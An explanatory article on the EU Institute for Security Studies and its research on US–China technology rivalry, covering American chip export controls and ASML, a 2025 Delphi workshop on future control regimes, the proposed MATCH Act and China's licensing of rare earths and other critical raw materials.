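# The EU Institute for Security Studies on US–China Technology Competition

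## The institute, its research and the terms of the debate

The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) is the EU's think tank on foreign and security policy. According to its official EU profile, it has headquarters in Paris, a liaison office in Brussels and a staff of 40 under its director, Steven Everts. Since 2024, a few of its analysts have followed the contest between the United States and China over technology and materials. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, while China restricts US access to metals and minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms firms need. European companies trade with both countries, and both sets of rules affect them.

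### Who runs the institute and who pays

EUISS began work in January 2002 as an autonomous agency. The Council of the European Union set its present rules in *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014). Member states fund the institute in proportion to their gross national income, and it may accept extra money from them or from EU institutions for particular projects. A board with one representative from each member state approves the yearly work programme and appoints the director. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, chairs the board, draws up the shortlist for director and gives the institute "operational direction". The budget needs a unanimous vote, so in principle a single government can delay it.

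The same decision guarantees the director and the analysts intellectual independence. Governments have a say in what the analysts study, but not in what they conclude. EUISS papers therefore carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' own. A recommendation in one of them is its author's advice to the EU and does not indicate what the EU intends to do.

The two most important authors here are Joris Teer and Tim Rühlig. Teer leads the institute's work on economic security and technology. Before that, Teer worked at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and was lead author of reports for several Dutch ministries, according to the EUISS profile *Joris Teer*. Rühlig joined in September 2024 as Senior Analyst for Global China, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). Rühlig came from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) but, according to DGAP, had spent the nine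 months to July 2024 on loan to the European Commission as a "China fellow" in the president's advisory hub.

### CHIPDIPLO

Much of the institute's work on chips comes from the Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative (CHIPDIPLO), a project it shared with three other think tanks. Institut Montaigne in Paris coordinates the project. The other partners in the first phase were the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), in Prague and Bratislava, and the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS), in Brussels, where Teer is also a doctoral candidate. The project started on 1 March 2025 and was planned to last 18 months. DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, provided 90% of the funding, according to the EUISS project page.

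The aim was to help the EU form something like a foreign policy for semiconductors. Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors* (2025), the press release for the launch, listed three priorities: to foresee risks to the industry, to get Europeans to coordinate on matters such as industrial policy and technology controls, and to build ties with experts in partner countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The work involved many meetings in a format diplomats call "track 2", in which people outside government talk unofficially and officials may listen in or get a summary later. One such dialogue, in Paris on 11 February 2026, brought together more than forty industry representatives, experts and policymakers from Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India, according to Institut Montaigne's *CHIDIPLO Paris Dialogue* (2026). Institut Montaigne also describes an exercise in which participants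 rehearsed a chip shortage and tried out the crisis measures in the EU Chips Act, the 2023 law that supports the European industry.

Some of the output is not public. The Commission's announcement, published in English by Silicon Semiconductor as *CHIPDIPLO consortium selected to support international diplomacy in semiconductors*, promised an internal "Risk Monitor" for policymakers and monthly updates to the Commission. On 19 February 2026, EUISS also presented the initiative to the Council's working party on telecommunications, a body of national officials. The Council of the European Union's *Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative* (2026), the note that circulated the slides, states that they express only the presenter's views and are not an official position of the Council.

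This closeness lets EUISS analysts watch officials and chip executives work through a shortage and learn which measures they find usable. Few outside researchers get that chance. The institute's proposals also reach people who could act on them.

The Commission's call for a second phase, EU Grants' *Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative* (2026), shows the possible drawback. It offers up to €975,000, again capped at 90% of costs. It calls for a "neutral and independent third party" to run the dialogues and an "advocacy work-stream" to promote the EU's chip policies, interests and achievements in Europe and abroad. These roles are hard to combine, because an organisation paid to promote a policy is poorly placed to report that the policy is failing.

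A Belgian research register's entry for *CHIPDIPLO* lists CEIAS and CSDS as "beneficiaries" of the grant and EUISS only as an "associated partner", which under the EU's standard grant rules cannot charge its costs to the grant. EUISS seems to have become less involved in the second phase. CEIAS's project page, *Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative (CHIPDIPLO)* (2026), says that the project won renewal in October 2026 and will run until September 2028. It names Teer as a senior adviser but no longer lists EUISS among the partners.

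The institute also publishes criticism of the EU. In November 2025 Teer published a commentary on European "complacency" over rare earths, and in July 2026 Everts complained that the EU kept putting off hard decisions about China. Both pieces appear in the EUISS catalogue *Economic security*. The 18 items in that catalogue, which goes back to June 2024, often recommend that the EU move faster or go further, but none has a summary that recommends fewer economic-security measures. That may simply be what the evidence supports, but it is also criticism that a department with an economic-security agenda can easily accept. If the institute's position limits its research, the limits probably show in the questions that nobody there takes up, such as whether subsidies for European chip plants are worth the money.

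### What the institute publishes

EUISS publishes most of its research as Briefs, which are short and address a single problem, and Chaillot Papers, which are book-like studies. It also publishes Commentaries, which are opinion pieces of a few pages, and the CHIPDIPLO papers.

Before 2024, the institute wrote more about Europe's dependence than about the US–China rivalry. Its *Technology* list includes a December 2020 Brief on security of supply and a July 2021 Chaillot Paper on European sovereignty, whose case studies include semiconductors.

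Since then the institute has published more on raw materials than on chips or AI. Five of the 18 items in its economic-security catalogue deal mainly with raw materials, including Teer's Chaillot Paper of May 2026 on Beijing's "critical raw material weapon". A sixth, Teer's Brief *Tech war 2.0* of December 2025, starts with the fight over technology but turns largely to minerals. No item is mainly about chips, and none is about AI.

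Rühlig's December 2024 Brief on Chinese legacy (older-generation) chips appears in EUISS's regional list, *China*. Two papers from 2025 belong to CHIPDIPLO. In one, Teer collected European views on what the "technology transfer regime" might look like in 2029. This regime is the full set of rules on exports, investment and research ties that determine which technology may reach another country. In the other paper, Teer, Riccardo Bosticco and Antonio Calcara asked whether Europe should aim to make its own chips or to make things that others cannot do without. EUISS and Institut Montaigne published a joint study of risks to the European chip sector in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe’s chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026).

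EUISS has published very little on AI. The autumn 2026 listing in its *Publications* has one Brief, *Feeding the beast*, on the energy supply for AI in Europe. The institute also held a roundtable on China's AI industry on 3 June 2026, which Rühlig chaired. According to the summary (EUISS, 2026), the panel discussed how Chinese firms keep producing competitive models despite American export controls, and how heavily Europe depends on American providers. The meeting ran under Chatham House rules, so the summary attributes no view to any speaker, and it cannot count as a research finding. Oddly, it also credits China with an expansion of power generation and computing capacity "that the US cannot match", a few paragraphs after describing Chinese firms as short of hardware.

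EUISS therefore covers AI policy mostly indirectly, through work on the chips that AI runs on and the materials that go into them. Teer or Rühlig wrote or co-wrote 15 of the 18 economic-security items, and Teer wrote or co-wrote 12 of them. Agreement between two EUISS papers is weak confirmation when the same person wrote both. Most of their colleagues work on other subjects. None of the ten items that EUISS published between 12 October and 25 November 2026, listed in a later edition of its *Publications*, was mainly about chips, materials or AI.

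### Who holds which stage of chip production

Making a chip involves firms in several countries, and at some stages they are almost impossible to replace. Most chip design software comes from American companies, and American firms, above all Nvidia, also design the leading AI chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon with light, and is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly serve older generations. Factories in Taiwan, chiefly TSMC's, manufacture most of the world's advanced chips. China refines most of the gallium and rare earths that the electronics industry uses, and it makes a growing share of legacy chips, which go into cars, machines, power grids and weapons.

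Analysts call a stage of a supply chain a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they can cut others off. A single country or region rarely has sole control of a chokepoint. ASML is considered Europe's strongest source of leverage, but Teer pointed out to the Financial Times, in a remark that EUISS reproduces, that the company has significant production in the United States. The German think tank MERICS made a related point some years ago in *The rise of geoeconomics and the need for a resilient European semiconductor*. European chip firms rely on American software and designs, so American rules can limit which Chinese customers they may serve. Rühlig told Deutsche Welle, according to EUISS, that without the most advanced American chips China might need "a decade or so" to catch up.

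### The terms

An export control is a rule that forbids selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of these rules for commercial technology. The Brussels think tank ECIPE (2024) describes their purpose as keeping pivotal technologies from potential foes, but it says governments want to secure their economic interests as well as their national security. Much of the dispute over chips stems from this overlap, because refusing a licence to keep a chip from an army also keeps it from a commercial rival, and the target has no reason to believe that the purpose was only military.

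Investment screening is government review of foreign investments, with the power to block those that threaten security. It closes a gap in export controls, because a foreign company barred from buying a machine might instead buy the firm that makes it.

Both tools serve economic security, which means protecting a country's economy against coercion, cut-off supplies and the loss of sensitive technology. These aims can conflict. Stopping technology from leaking to China may provoke China into cutting off supplies, so a government that wants to keep supplies flowing may have to let some technology go. For Europeans, economic security also involves protection against Washington, which can coerce them or cut off supplies too.

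Decoupling means broadly severing economic ties. De-risking means reducing only the dependencies judged dangerous, and it has been the EU's preferred term since Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took it up in 2023. The difference between the two depends on which dependencies are judged dangerous. Few people would object to a second source of rare-earth magnets for fighter jets. Legacy chips are a harder case because they are cheap, ordinary and found in nearly all electronics. A policy that treated every Chinese legacy chip as a danger would amount to decoupling in a large part of the economy.

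### How a Delphi workshop runs

Researchers have no data on some questions in this field, such as what American export rules will look like in 2029. One way to approach these questions is a Delphi workshop, in which experts answer a survey, discuss the results and answer again.

Suppose the organisers ask twenty people from industry, government and research to rate, from one to five, how badly a total American ban on chip sales to China would hurt Europe. Each person answers alone, so that nobody follows the most senior voice. The organisers then show the group the spread of answers, and those who answered one or five explain why. This is often the most useful part, because the people who answered five may have been thinking of Chinese retaliation and the others only of lost sales. Everyone then answers again. The organisers report the second set of answers, ideally beside the first, so that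 readers can see how far opinion moved.

If the answers converge, the participants may have learned from one another, or the more hesitant may have given way. The averages alone cannot show which happened, so the written reasons matter just as much. The result also depends heavily on who is invited. Executives who sell to China know best what a ban would cost, but they also have the most to lose from one. With twenty participants, changing two or three could shift the average noticeably. A Delphi result is best read as a record of what a particular group of informed people thought after talking to each other, and it does not measure the probability of any scenario.

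## American controls on chips and AI, and how they bind European firms

The United States tightened its controls on technology for China for about eight years, then began to trade some of them away in the second half of 2025. In *Tech War 2.0* (2025), the institute's main account of this period, Teer worries that Washington can now strike deals that help American exporters while keeping the power to stop European exporters.

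### From Huawei to the H200

The first Trump administration mostly targeted particular organisations. It banned sales of American and allied technology to the Chinese telecoms group Huawei and related companies. It also blacklisted chip developers, research institutes linked to the Chinese army, and firms suspected of helping with surveillance in Xinjiang.

The Biden administration moved on to restricting whole categories of goods. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies. By the time Biden left office, Washington was blocking shipments to China of AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, advanced memory chips, chipmaking machines and design software. Teer gives two reasons for the policy. Better AI could help the Chinese army close the gap with the American one, and leadership in new industries would give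 Beijing more money for arms. The second reason could justify controls on almost any profitable technology, since the profits could help to pay for an army.

Early in its second term, the Trump administration went further and banned exports of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip. Teer dates this to February 2025, which is apparently a mistake, since Nvidia disclosed the new licence requirement in April. Washington soon let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue, after China's export controls on critical raw materials caused shortages in American industry. In December 2025 Trump also offered China the stronger H200, for a 25% cut. These fees are hard to reconcile with the security argument, because taking a share of the revenue doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army.

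Teer objects that the deals removed obstacles only for American firms. That is fair, but Nvidia has gained less from the policy than Teer might have expected. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows H200 exports to China case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped selling the chips there. Less advanced chips still brought the company $2.4 billion from China in its latest quarter.

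### Whether the American lead has held

Rühlig's estimate of "a decade or so" is for chips. EUISS quotes him as saying that Beijing faces a "brick wall" of technological limits and American sanctions in that field.

The gap is far smaller in AI models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the strongest American systems by some months. This is consistent with Rühlig's argument, because a company can build a good model without good domestic chips. It can use its hardware more efficiently, rent American chips in a foreign data centre or buy smuggled ones. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China. One of the bills now before Congress would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad.

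The evidence on chips themselves is thinner. At an EUISS workshop in April 2025, one industry participant pointed out that Huawei had kept improving its chip production despite years of American controls. Another expected China to build its own EUV machines within ten years, which is close to Rühlig's figure. Participants also admitted that trustworthy information on Chinese progress is scarce, according to Teer's report on the workshop, published by Institut Montaigne. Rühlig's short comment does not define catching up, so it is more useful as a rough judgement than as a testable forecast.

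According to EUISS, the panel at its June 2026 roundtable on Chinese AI asked whether China is pursuing the same goal as the United States or mainly wants to spread AI widely through its economy. In the second case, a lag of a few months at the frontier would do China little harm. The panel also discussed whether EU regulation and slow decisions could leave Europe further behind.

### How an American control reaches ASML

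ASML needs a Dutch export licence to ship its most sensitive machines from the Netherlands to China. European licensing is based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral list of controlled military and dual-use goods, but the Dutch government can also control goods that are not on the list. The simplest way for the United States to stop a sale is therefore to persuade the Dutch government to refuse the licence.

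The Dutch government has withheld a licence to export EUV machines to China since 2019, and ASML has never shipped one there. In 2023 the Netherlands, acting with the United States and Japan, extended its controls to certain DUV machines.

If persuasion fails, Washington can use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The rule lets the Commerce Department require an American licence for a machine built in the Netherlands, even if the Dutch government has approved the sale. A company that ships without the licence risks fines, criminal prosecution and the loss of its American suppliers.

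Washington does not need to use the rule each time. Teer's workshop report notes that EU governments know the United States may bypass them if they do not comply quickly. American pressure can therefore have much to do with a Dutch licensing decision, even though the decision is legally a national one.

The Dutch and American governments have power over lithography machines that ASML sold years ago, because the machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, and Dutch controls can cover both. Teer concludes that The Hague, and by extension Washington, could take some existing Chinese chip production offline. In June 2025, European officials and industry representatives led Teer to believe that a large expansion of American controls on ASML was imminent, possibly including a halt to servicing. Washington changed course before any such expansion happened. Some workshop participants doubted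 that a halt would do lasting damage, because they expected Chinese engineers to learn to run the machines alone. If they are right, a halt would delay China once and give it a strong reason never to depend on ASML again.

### Why firms expect to obey

The EU has already tried and failed to protect its companies from American rules. When the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU turned to its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Oil companies then risked American prosecution if they stayed in Iran and a European penalty if they left, which Teer calls "a slap on the wrist from Brussels". They stopped developing Iran's oil reserves.

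Chip firms have more to lose by obeying American rules than most European companies had in Iran, because China is one of their largest markets. But they also depend more on the United States. The workshop participants listed sales to American customers, American technology and intellectual property, and trade in dollars as forms of this dependence. They did not think that the blocking statute, or encouragement from the Commission to ignore American rules, would change their firms' decisions. They also did not expect Washington to give way if the EU threatened to withhold chip technology from the United States or move closer to China.

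Many of these participants were lawyers and compliance staff, whose job is to keep their companies out of legal trouble, so one would expect them to predict that firms would obey. But they are also the people a chief executive would consult before defying Washington.

### The April 2025 workshop

EUISS held the workshop on 9 April 2025 with thirteen representatives of ten European chip companies and research organisations. It was a Delphi exercise in which participants read a discussion paper beforehand and talked for three hours between two anonymous surveys. The first survey received ten responses, some written jointly by colleagues, and the second received nine.

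The survey asked about four scenarios for January 2029, when Trump's second term ends. In one, the US government tires of negotiating with allies and expands its controls, imposing its own rules on older chipmaking machines, servicing, lenses, lasers and chemicals. In another, a unified EU regime that Teer calls "Fortress Europe", a new EU body decides on chip exports to China, and the Commission encourages companies to ignore conflicting American rules.

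In the coalition scenario, most EU members, the United States and Asian partners revive CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet Union. They deny China nearly all the kinds of technology that they already deny Russia. In the US–China bargain scenario, Trump removes the controls added since Biden left office, and China promises to buy more American goods, including chips.

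The table below shows the final averages on a scale from 0 to 10. The first column measures likelihood, and the third measures how well the regime would keep Western technology from strengthening China's armed forces. In the other columns, a higher score is better for Europe.

| Scenario | Likelihood | In the EU's interest | Effect on China's military | Safety of European competitiveness | Leverage over Washington |
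|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding US controls | 7.89 | 2.78 | 4.44 | 2.89 | 2.11 |
| Unified EU regime | 3.22 | 6.44 | 4.00 | 5.22 | 4.89 |
| Western coalition | 3.44 | 5.55 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| US–China bargain | 4.89 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 3.44 | 2.56 |

Respondents thought the two outcomes they liked least were also the most likely. They doubted the EU would build its own regime, because some national capitals have only "a handful" of officials working on these questions, while the American export control bureau employs hundreds. Several participants thought only a shock such as a blockade of Taiwan combined with an American exit from NATO would change this.

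More surprisingly, respondents preferred a strict coalition to a bargain that would relax controls. China has become a "must have" market for most European chip firms, which need large sales to pay for research. But respondents feared that under a bargain Chinese customers would favour American chips, while subsidised Chinese producers kept taking market share from Europeans. Under a coalition, European firms would lose sales in China but could gain a large protected market elsewhere. Respondents also expected a fairer hearing from a permanent committee than from an American agency issuing sudden orders. Their preference for strict rules depended on protection from cheap Chinese competition, so these scores are not evidence of industry support for export controls alone.

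After the discussion, participants scored all four scenarios lower on the EU's interest. The score for expanding US controls fell the most, from 3.8 to 2.78. Participants nearly agreed on how likely those controls were, with every answer in the final round a 7, 8 or 9. They disagreed about what Trump would do, and their likelihood scores for the bargain ranged from 2 to 8, with an average of 4.89.

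Nine answers are too few to support fine distinctions. The coalition's total likelihood score was only two points higher than the unified EU regime's, so one person could have erased the difference. The scores also cannot be read as probabilities, because the four likelihoods, each out of 10, add up to more than 19 even though the scenarios are largely alternatives.

The sample also left out governments, chip buyers and arms manufacturers, all of whom have a stake in the EU's interest. Each response counted equally, whether it came from a giant company or a small laboratory, and EUISS kept the written explanations private to protect anonymity. Teer's report goes too far in concluding that European inaction "will result" in one of the two disliked regimes, because the survey did not test what would happen if the EU acted differently.

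### Investment screening under the scenarios

Both multilateral scenarios would also change who may buy European technology companies. Under the unified EU regime, a joint screening system would automatically block takeovers in photonics, quantum technology, cryptography and radar. The block would apply to American as well as Chinese buyers, to keep technology that Washington needs under European ownership. A government that rejected a takeover would immediately tell all the others why, making it harder for the investor to try again in another country.

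The coalition would treat American buyers as partners and reject almost all Chinese investment in high-tech industries. Its members would largely harmonise their screening rules and automatically share each refusal. Companies could appeal to a joint board to let an investment through.

EU policy has moved only part of the way toward the workshop scenario, in which the EU makes a single decision. The Commission proposed a revised investment screening law in January 2024, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The deal would require every member state to screen investments in sensitive fields, including semiconductors, but would leave the final decision to the national government concerned.

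### The forecast and the MATCH Act

Since the workshop, American policy has moved towards two of the scenarios. The administration's chip sales look like part of the US–China bargain scenario. They go further in one respect, because in that scenario controls only return to their level at the end of Biden's term, when Washington was already blocking chips weaker than the H200. Congress has also taken up a bill that closely resembles the scenario in which US controls expand.

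Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would ban exports of DUV machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip firms as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, explains that if they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to their chipmaking tools built with American technology.

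An administration can now tighten or relax such controls as it likes. The bill would put them into law and make them very hard to change, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. This would give Europeans some of the predictability that the workshop participants wanted, but on terms set in Washington.

According to EUISS, Teer told the Belgian magazine Knack that Congress hopes to curb China's growing share of the legacy chip market. This aim is much wider than keeping the best AI chips from the Chinese army, and it would affect more of ASML's business. Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) that China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025. ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

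In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, and described it as barring both sales and servicing. Negotiators have since softened the servicing rule, so ASML could service restricted tools in China with American permission. JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to a Taiwanese press report by 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Dassen has an interest in saying so, but some workshop participants made the same argument.

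The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays POLITICO. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them, and that European controls have "no leakage". However, the gap that the bill's supporters complain about is mainly the machines and services that European law allows ASML to sell.

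This is more European unity than the workshop participants might have expected, but it is not a single EU regime. The Dutch argue that each country should set its own export rules, which is as much a reason to refuse a licensing agency in Brussels as one in Washington.

The bill is not yet law. In July Senate leaders planned to fold it and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the text.

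The workshop's highest likelihood score therefore looks reasonable, but the pressure for tighter controls came from Congress, not the Trump administration. The scenario had the administration expanding its controls throughout 2025, but it loosened some of them in the second half of the year. No participant proposed a scenario in which Washington relaxed controls on American chips while tightening those on European machines, although they warned that it might treat European exports more harshly than its own. Their prediction that companies will obey has not yet been tested. If the bill passes this month and the 150 days start immediately, the deadline for The Hague will fall in about May 2027.

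## China's export controls on critical raw materials

Since 2023 China has required export licences for a growing list of metals and minerals. In 2025 it added rare earths and magnets and sharply cut supplies to almost every country. Teer (2026) argues in *Beijing's critical raw material weapon* that these controls started as retaliation for American tariffs and chip rules, and that Beijing then found it could also use them to gather intelligence, win concessions and weaken foreign industries, including Europe's. China has this power because it mines or refines at least 70% of world output of 17 of the 34 raw materials that the EU lists as critical, meaning economically vital and at risk of supply failure.

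Teer interviewed 55 people between August 2024 and April 2026, 40 from the EU and 15 from the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The paper lists none from China, so Teer infers Beijing's motives from its actions and publications. The paper also draws on a Delphi workshop with 33 participants in December 2024. The workshop took place four months before the rare-earth controls, so participants could discuss Europe's dependence but not the shortages that followed.

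### How production moved to China

China refines practically all the world's new gallium, used in chips for radars and phones, and 74% of its germanium, used in fibre-optic cables and night-vision equipment. It also mines about two-thirds of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 related metals, refines more than 90% of them and makes 94% of the permanent magnets that contain them. It refines close to 100% of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths.

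In 1990, Western countries still mined most of the world's rare earths and refined almost 90% of its gallium. China has a third of known rare-earth deposits, but Teer attributes its dominance mainly to policy. According to one estimate in the paper, Chinese rare-earth producers received $9–10 billion in state support between 2010 and 2019. Beijing also gave state-owned companies high production quotas, supplied cheap energy and tolerated severe pollution. Since 2008 it has banned exports of some rare-earth processing technology.

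China put about 31% of the gallium produced between 2005 and 2020 into stockpiles. The stockpiles reached about 948 tonnes, roughly a year of world production at today's rate, and releasing even part of them could make the price collapse. European plants made almost 30% of the world's gallium in the 2000s, but the last ones closed in 2013 and 2015. The American rare-earth miner Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, partly because Chinese overproduction had pushed prices down. Private investors have good reason not to build a refinery, since China could lower the price before the refinery had paid for itself.

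### The controls and the licences

Teer writes that Beijing added materials to its control list "whenever" Washington imposed tariffs or chip restrictions. The table shows the sequence.

| American measure | Chinese controls that followed |
|---|---|
| Early 2023: controls on chipmaking machines, with Dutch and Japanese support | July 2023: gallium and germanium |
| October 2023: wider chip controls | October 2023: graphite |
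| None listed | August 2024: antimony |
| February 2025: extra 10% tariff | February 2025: tungsten and four other metals |
| April 2025: "reciprocal" tariffs | April 2025: seven rare earths and magnets containing some of them |
| September 2025: Affiliates Rule, which extended blacklists to subsidiaries | October 2025: five more rare earths, battery technology and extraterritorial rules |

The pattern is strong, but antimony doesn't fit it. In October 2024 Beijing also began requiring rare-earth companies to record their sales in a tracking system, half a year before it restricted rare-earth exports. Beijing was evidently preparing before Trump's tariffs, although a government expecting a trade war would have prepared even if it only meant to retaliate.

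Under the licence requirement, China's Ministry of Commerce can approve an application quickly, reject it or leave it pending, which lets it vary the pressure without announcing anything. According to Teer, it has refused every European or partner application for military use. Public evidence of the damage is limited, partly because arms makers are secretive. Leonardo DRS, an American subsidiary of the Italian defence group, said in 2025 that it had drawn on its safety stock of germanium, and the German arms maker Rheinmetall holds about a year's supply of rare earths. Neither company reported that production had stopped.

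Exports of most materials recovered in late 2025 but stayed below their earlier levels. Teer thinks Beijing avoided cutting off exports entirely because that would have set off an all-out search for other suppliers. That is plausible, though an overloaded ministry could have produced a similar pattern, at least in the first months.

### A magnet's route to a European factory

The neodymium magnets a European company might buy from China for electric motors contain small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, which help them withstand heat. Because of these two metals, China has required a licence to export the magnets since 4 April 2025.

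The Chinese supplier applies to the ministry and describes the product, its end-user and the transport route. The European buyer may have to hand over production data, customer names and pictures of its factory, and sometimes photographs or drawings of the component. If the ministry decides that the shipment may affect national security, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, must also approve it.

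The official time limit for deciding on an application is 45 days. By early September 2025, five months after the controls began, the ministry had approved only 19 of the 141 applications in a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China. The companies surveyed reported seven production stoppages in August and expected 46 more in September. In a later survey, 40% said that the controls had added more than two months to delivery times. That figure excludes the 56 of 131 respondents who expected no effect, so it overstates the problem for European business as a whole.

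A few dozen European companies have suppliers with "general licences", so those suppliers don't need separate approval for each shipment. The licences limit a company's yearly purchases to its average over the previous three years, and its quarterly purchases to a quarter of that. A company that bought 9,000 kg of magnets in total from 2023 to 2025 could buy 3,000 kg in 2026, and no more than 750 kg in any quarter. (In Teer's version of this example, the company bought 9,000 kg every year, which doesn't match the rule.) The company cannot build a stockpile, and would have to find extra magnets elsewhere to double its output.

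Magnets also cost more to make outside China. In 2025, dysprosium and terbium were four times as expensive in Europe as in China. Manufacturers can, however, export complete motors and cars from China without a licence, even if they contain the same magnets. This gives them a reason to move there, and 11% of the affected companies planned to produce more in their existing Chinese plants. But one in three was looking for suppliers outside China, so the controls may be driving away more business than they attract. Teer gives much less attention to this second group.

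### The Busan truce

The rules China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. They would require a Chinese licence for trade between other countries if controlled Chinese material made up 0.1% or more of a product's value. Using Chinese equipment at any stage of production could also trigger the requirement. On the broadest reading, Volkswagen would need Beijing's permission to ship a car from the EU to the United States. Teer reports that Chinese officials have not told European companies whether the rules would apply to finished products or only to parts such as magnets.

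Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered tariffs and paused new technology restrictions, and China suspended the 9 October rules for a year. The April 2025 licensing rules remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The truce therefore only eased the licensing that had caused the shortages.

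The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but on 9 November the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China has also extended a separate suspension of its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States to 27 January, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times, but the ban on sales to American military users remains.

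Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they spoke warmly but reached no settlement on AI chips or export controls. European companies will learn in January whether the October rules take effect, and their governments are not part of the talks.

### What moved Washington

Teer writes that China "forced" the Trump administration to lower its tariffs. The timing supports this claim. Soon after the April controls, American carmakers warned the White House that they might have to move production to China. Washington then cut tariffs, let Nvidia sell the H20 chip again and dropped its plan for wider controls on ASML's machines.

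But Washington had other reasons to bargain, since the tariffs raised costs for American importers and Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back. Teer is more cautious about the change in technology policy, writing that Beijing achieved it "partly" by using rare earths. The Europeans who told Teer about the ASML plan could see that Washington had changed course, but not necessarily why. The shortages very probably gave the administration a reason to settle sooner, but it is much less certain that it would have kept the tariffs and chip controls if the shortages hadn't happened.

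The shortages did not permanently stop American restrictions either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente, and Congress is still pursuing the MATCH Act, which is aimed at sales of chipmaking machines.

### Whether Europe is a target

Many Europeans regard their shortages as collateral damage from the US–China dispute. If China had restricted sales only to the United States, American companies could have bought the same materials through Europe or Japan. Teer accepts that preventing this was probably China's initial reason for requiring licences for exports to every country. It would also explain why China forbids European companies to re-export controlled materials to the United States.

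Before the EU–China summit in July 2025, China pressed the EU to drop its duties on Chinese electric cars and sought access to more advanced ASML machines in return for rare earth supplies. The aim of keeping rare earths out of American weapons does not explain these demands, because neither concession would have served it. China's refusal to supply European arms makers is weaker evidence of other aims. European and American defence companies supply each other with parts, so the refusal could also have been meant to keep rare earths out of American weapons.

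The day after the Busan summit, Beijing told the EU that its looser licensing would also apply to Europe, which is consistent with Europe not having been a target. However, a European metals trader said that selling a tonne of terbium to Europe took three to four weeks, compared with three to four days for the United States. One trader's experience is weak evidence, but if the controls were aimed only at Americans, sales to Europe should have been faster.

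Europe was probably not the main reason for the controls, but China used them against Europe once they were in place. A lasting deal between Washington and Beijing therefore might not restore Europe's supplies.

The Chinese government presents its controls as a matter of national security. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade policy institute, told Global Times that they also help prevent international instability. Refusing military buyers fits the security argument, but asking for lower car duties does not. Zhou also said that clear signals let companies plan ahead, but 39% of the affected companies in the later European survey complained that the licensing process lacked transparency.

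### Japan in 2026

China has also used these controls against Japan, in a dispute unrelated to American tariffs. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military and for any purpose that could strengthen it. Chavez (2026) noted in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* that Beijing did not specify which items the ban covered. Teer reports that supplies of gallium, germanium, dysprosium and terbium to Japan stopped entirely in January and February.

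By June, tungsten and magnet materials had also stopped arriving and carmakers were suffering, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Watanabe, Mita and Walker (2026) reported in *China and Japan Tensions* that China banned sales of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese entities later that month and put another 20 on a watch list.

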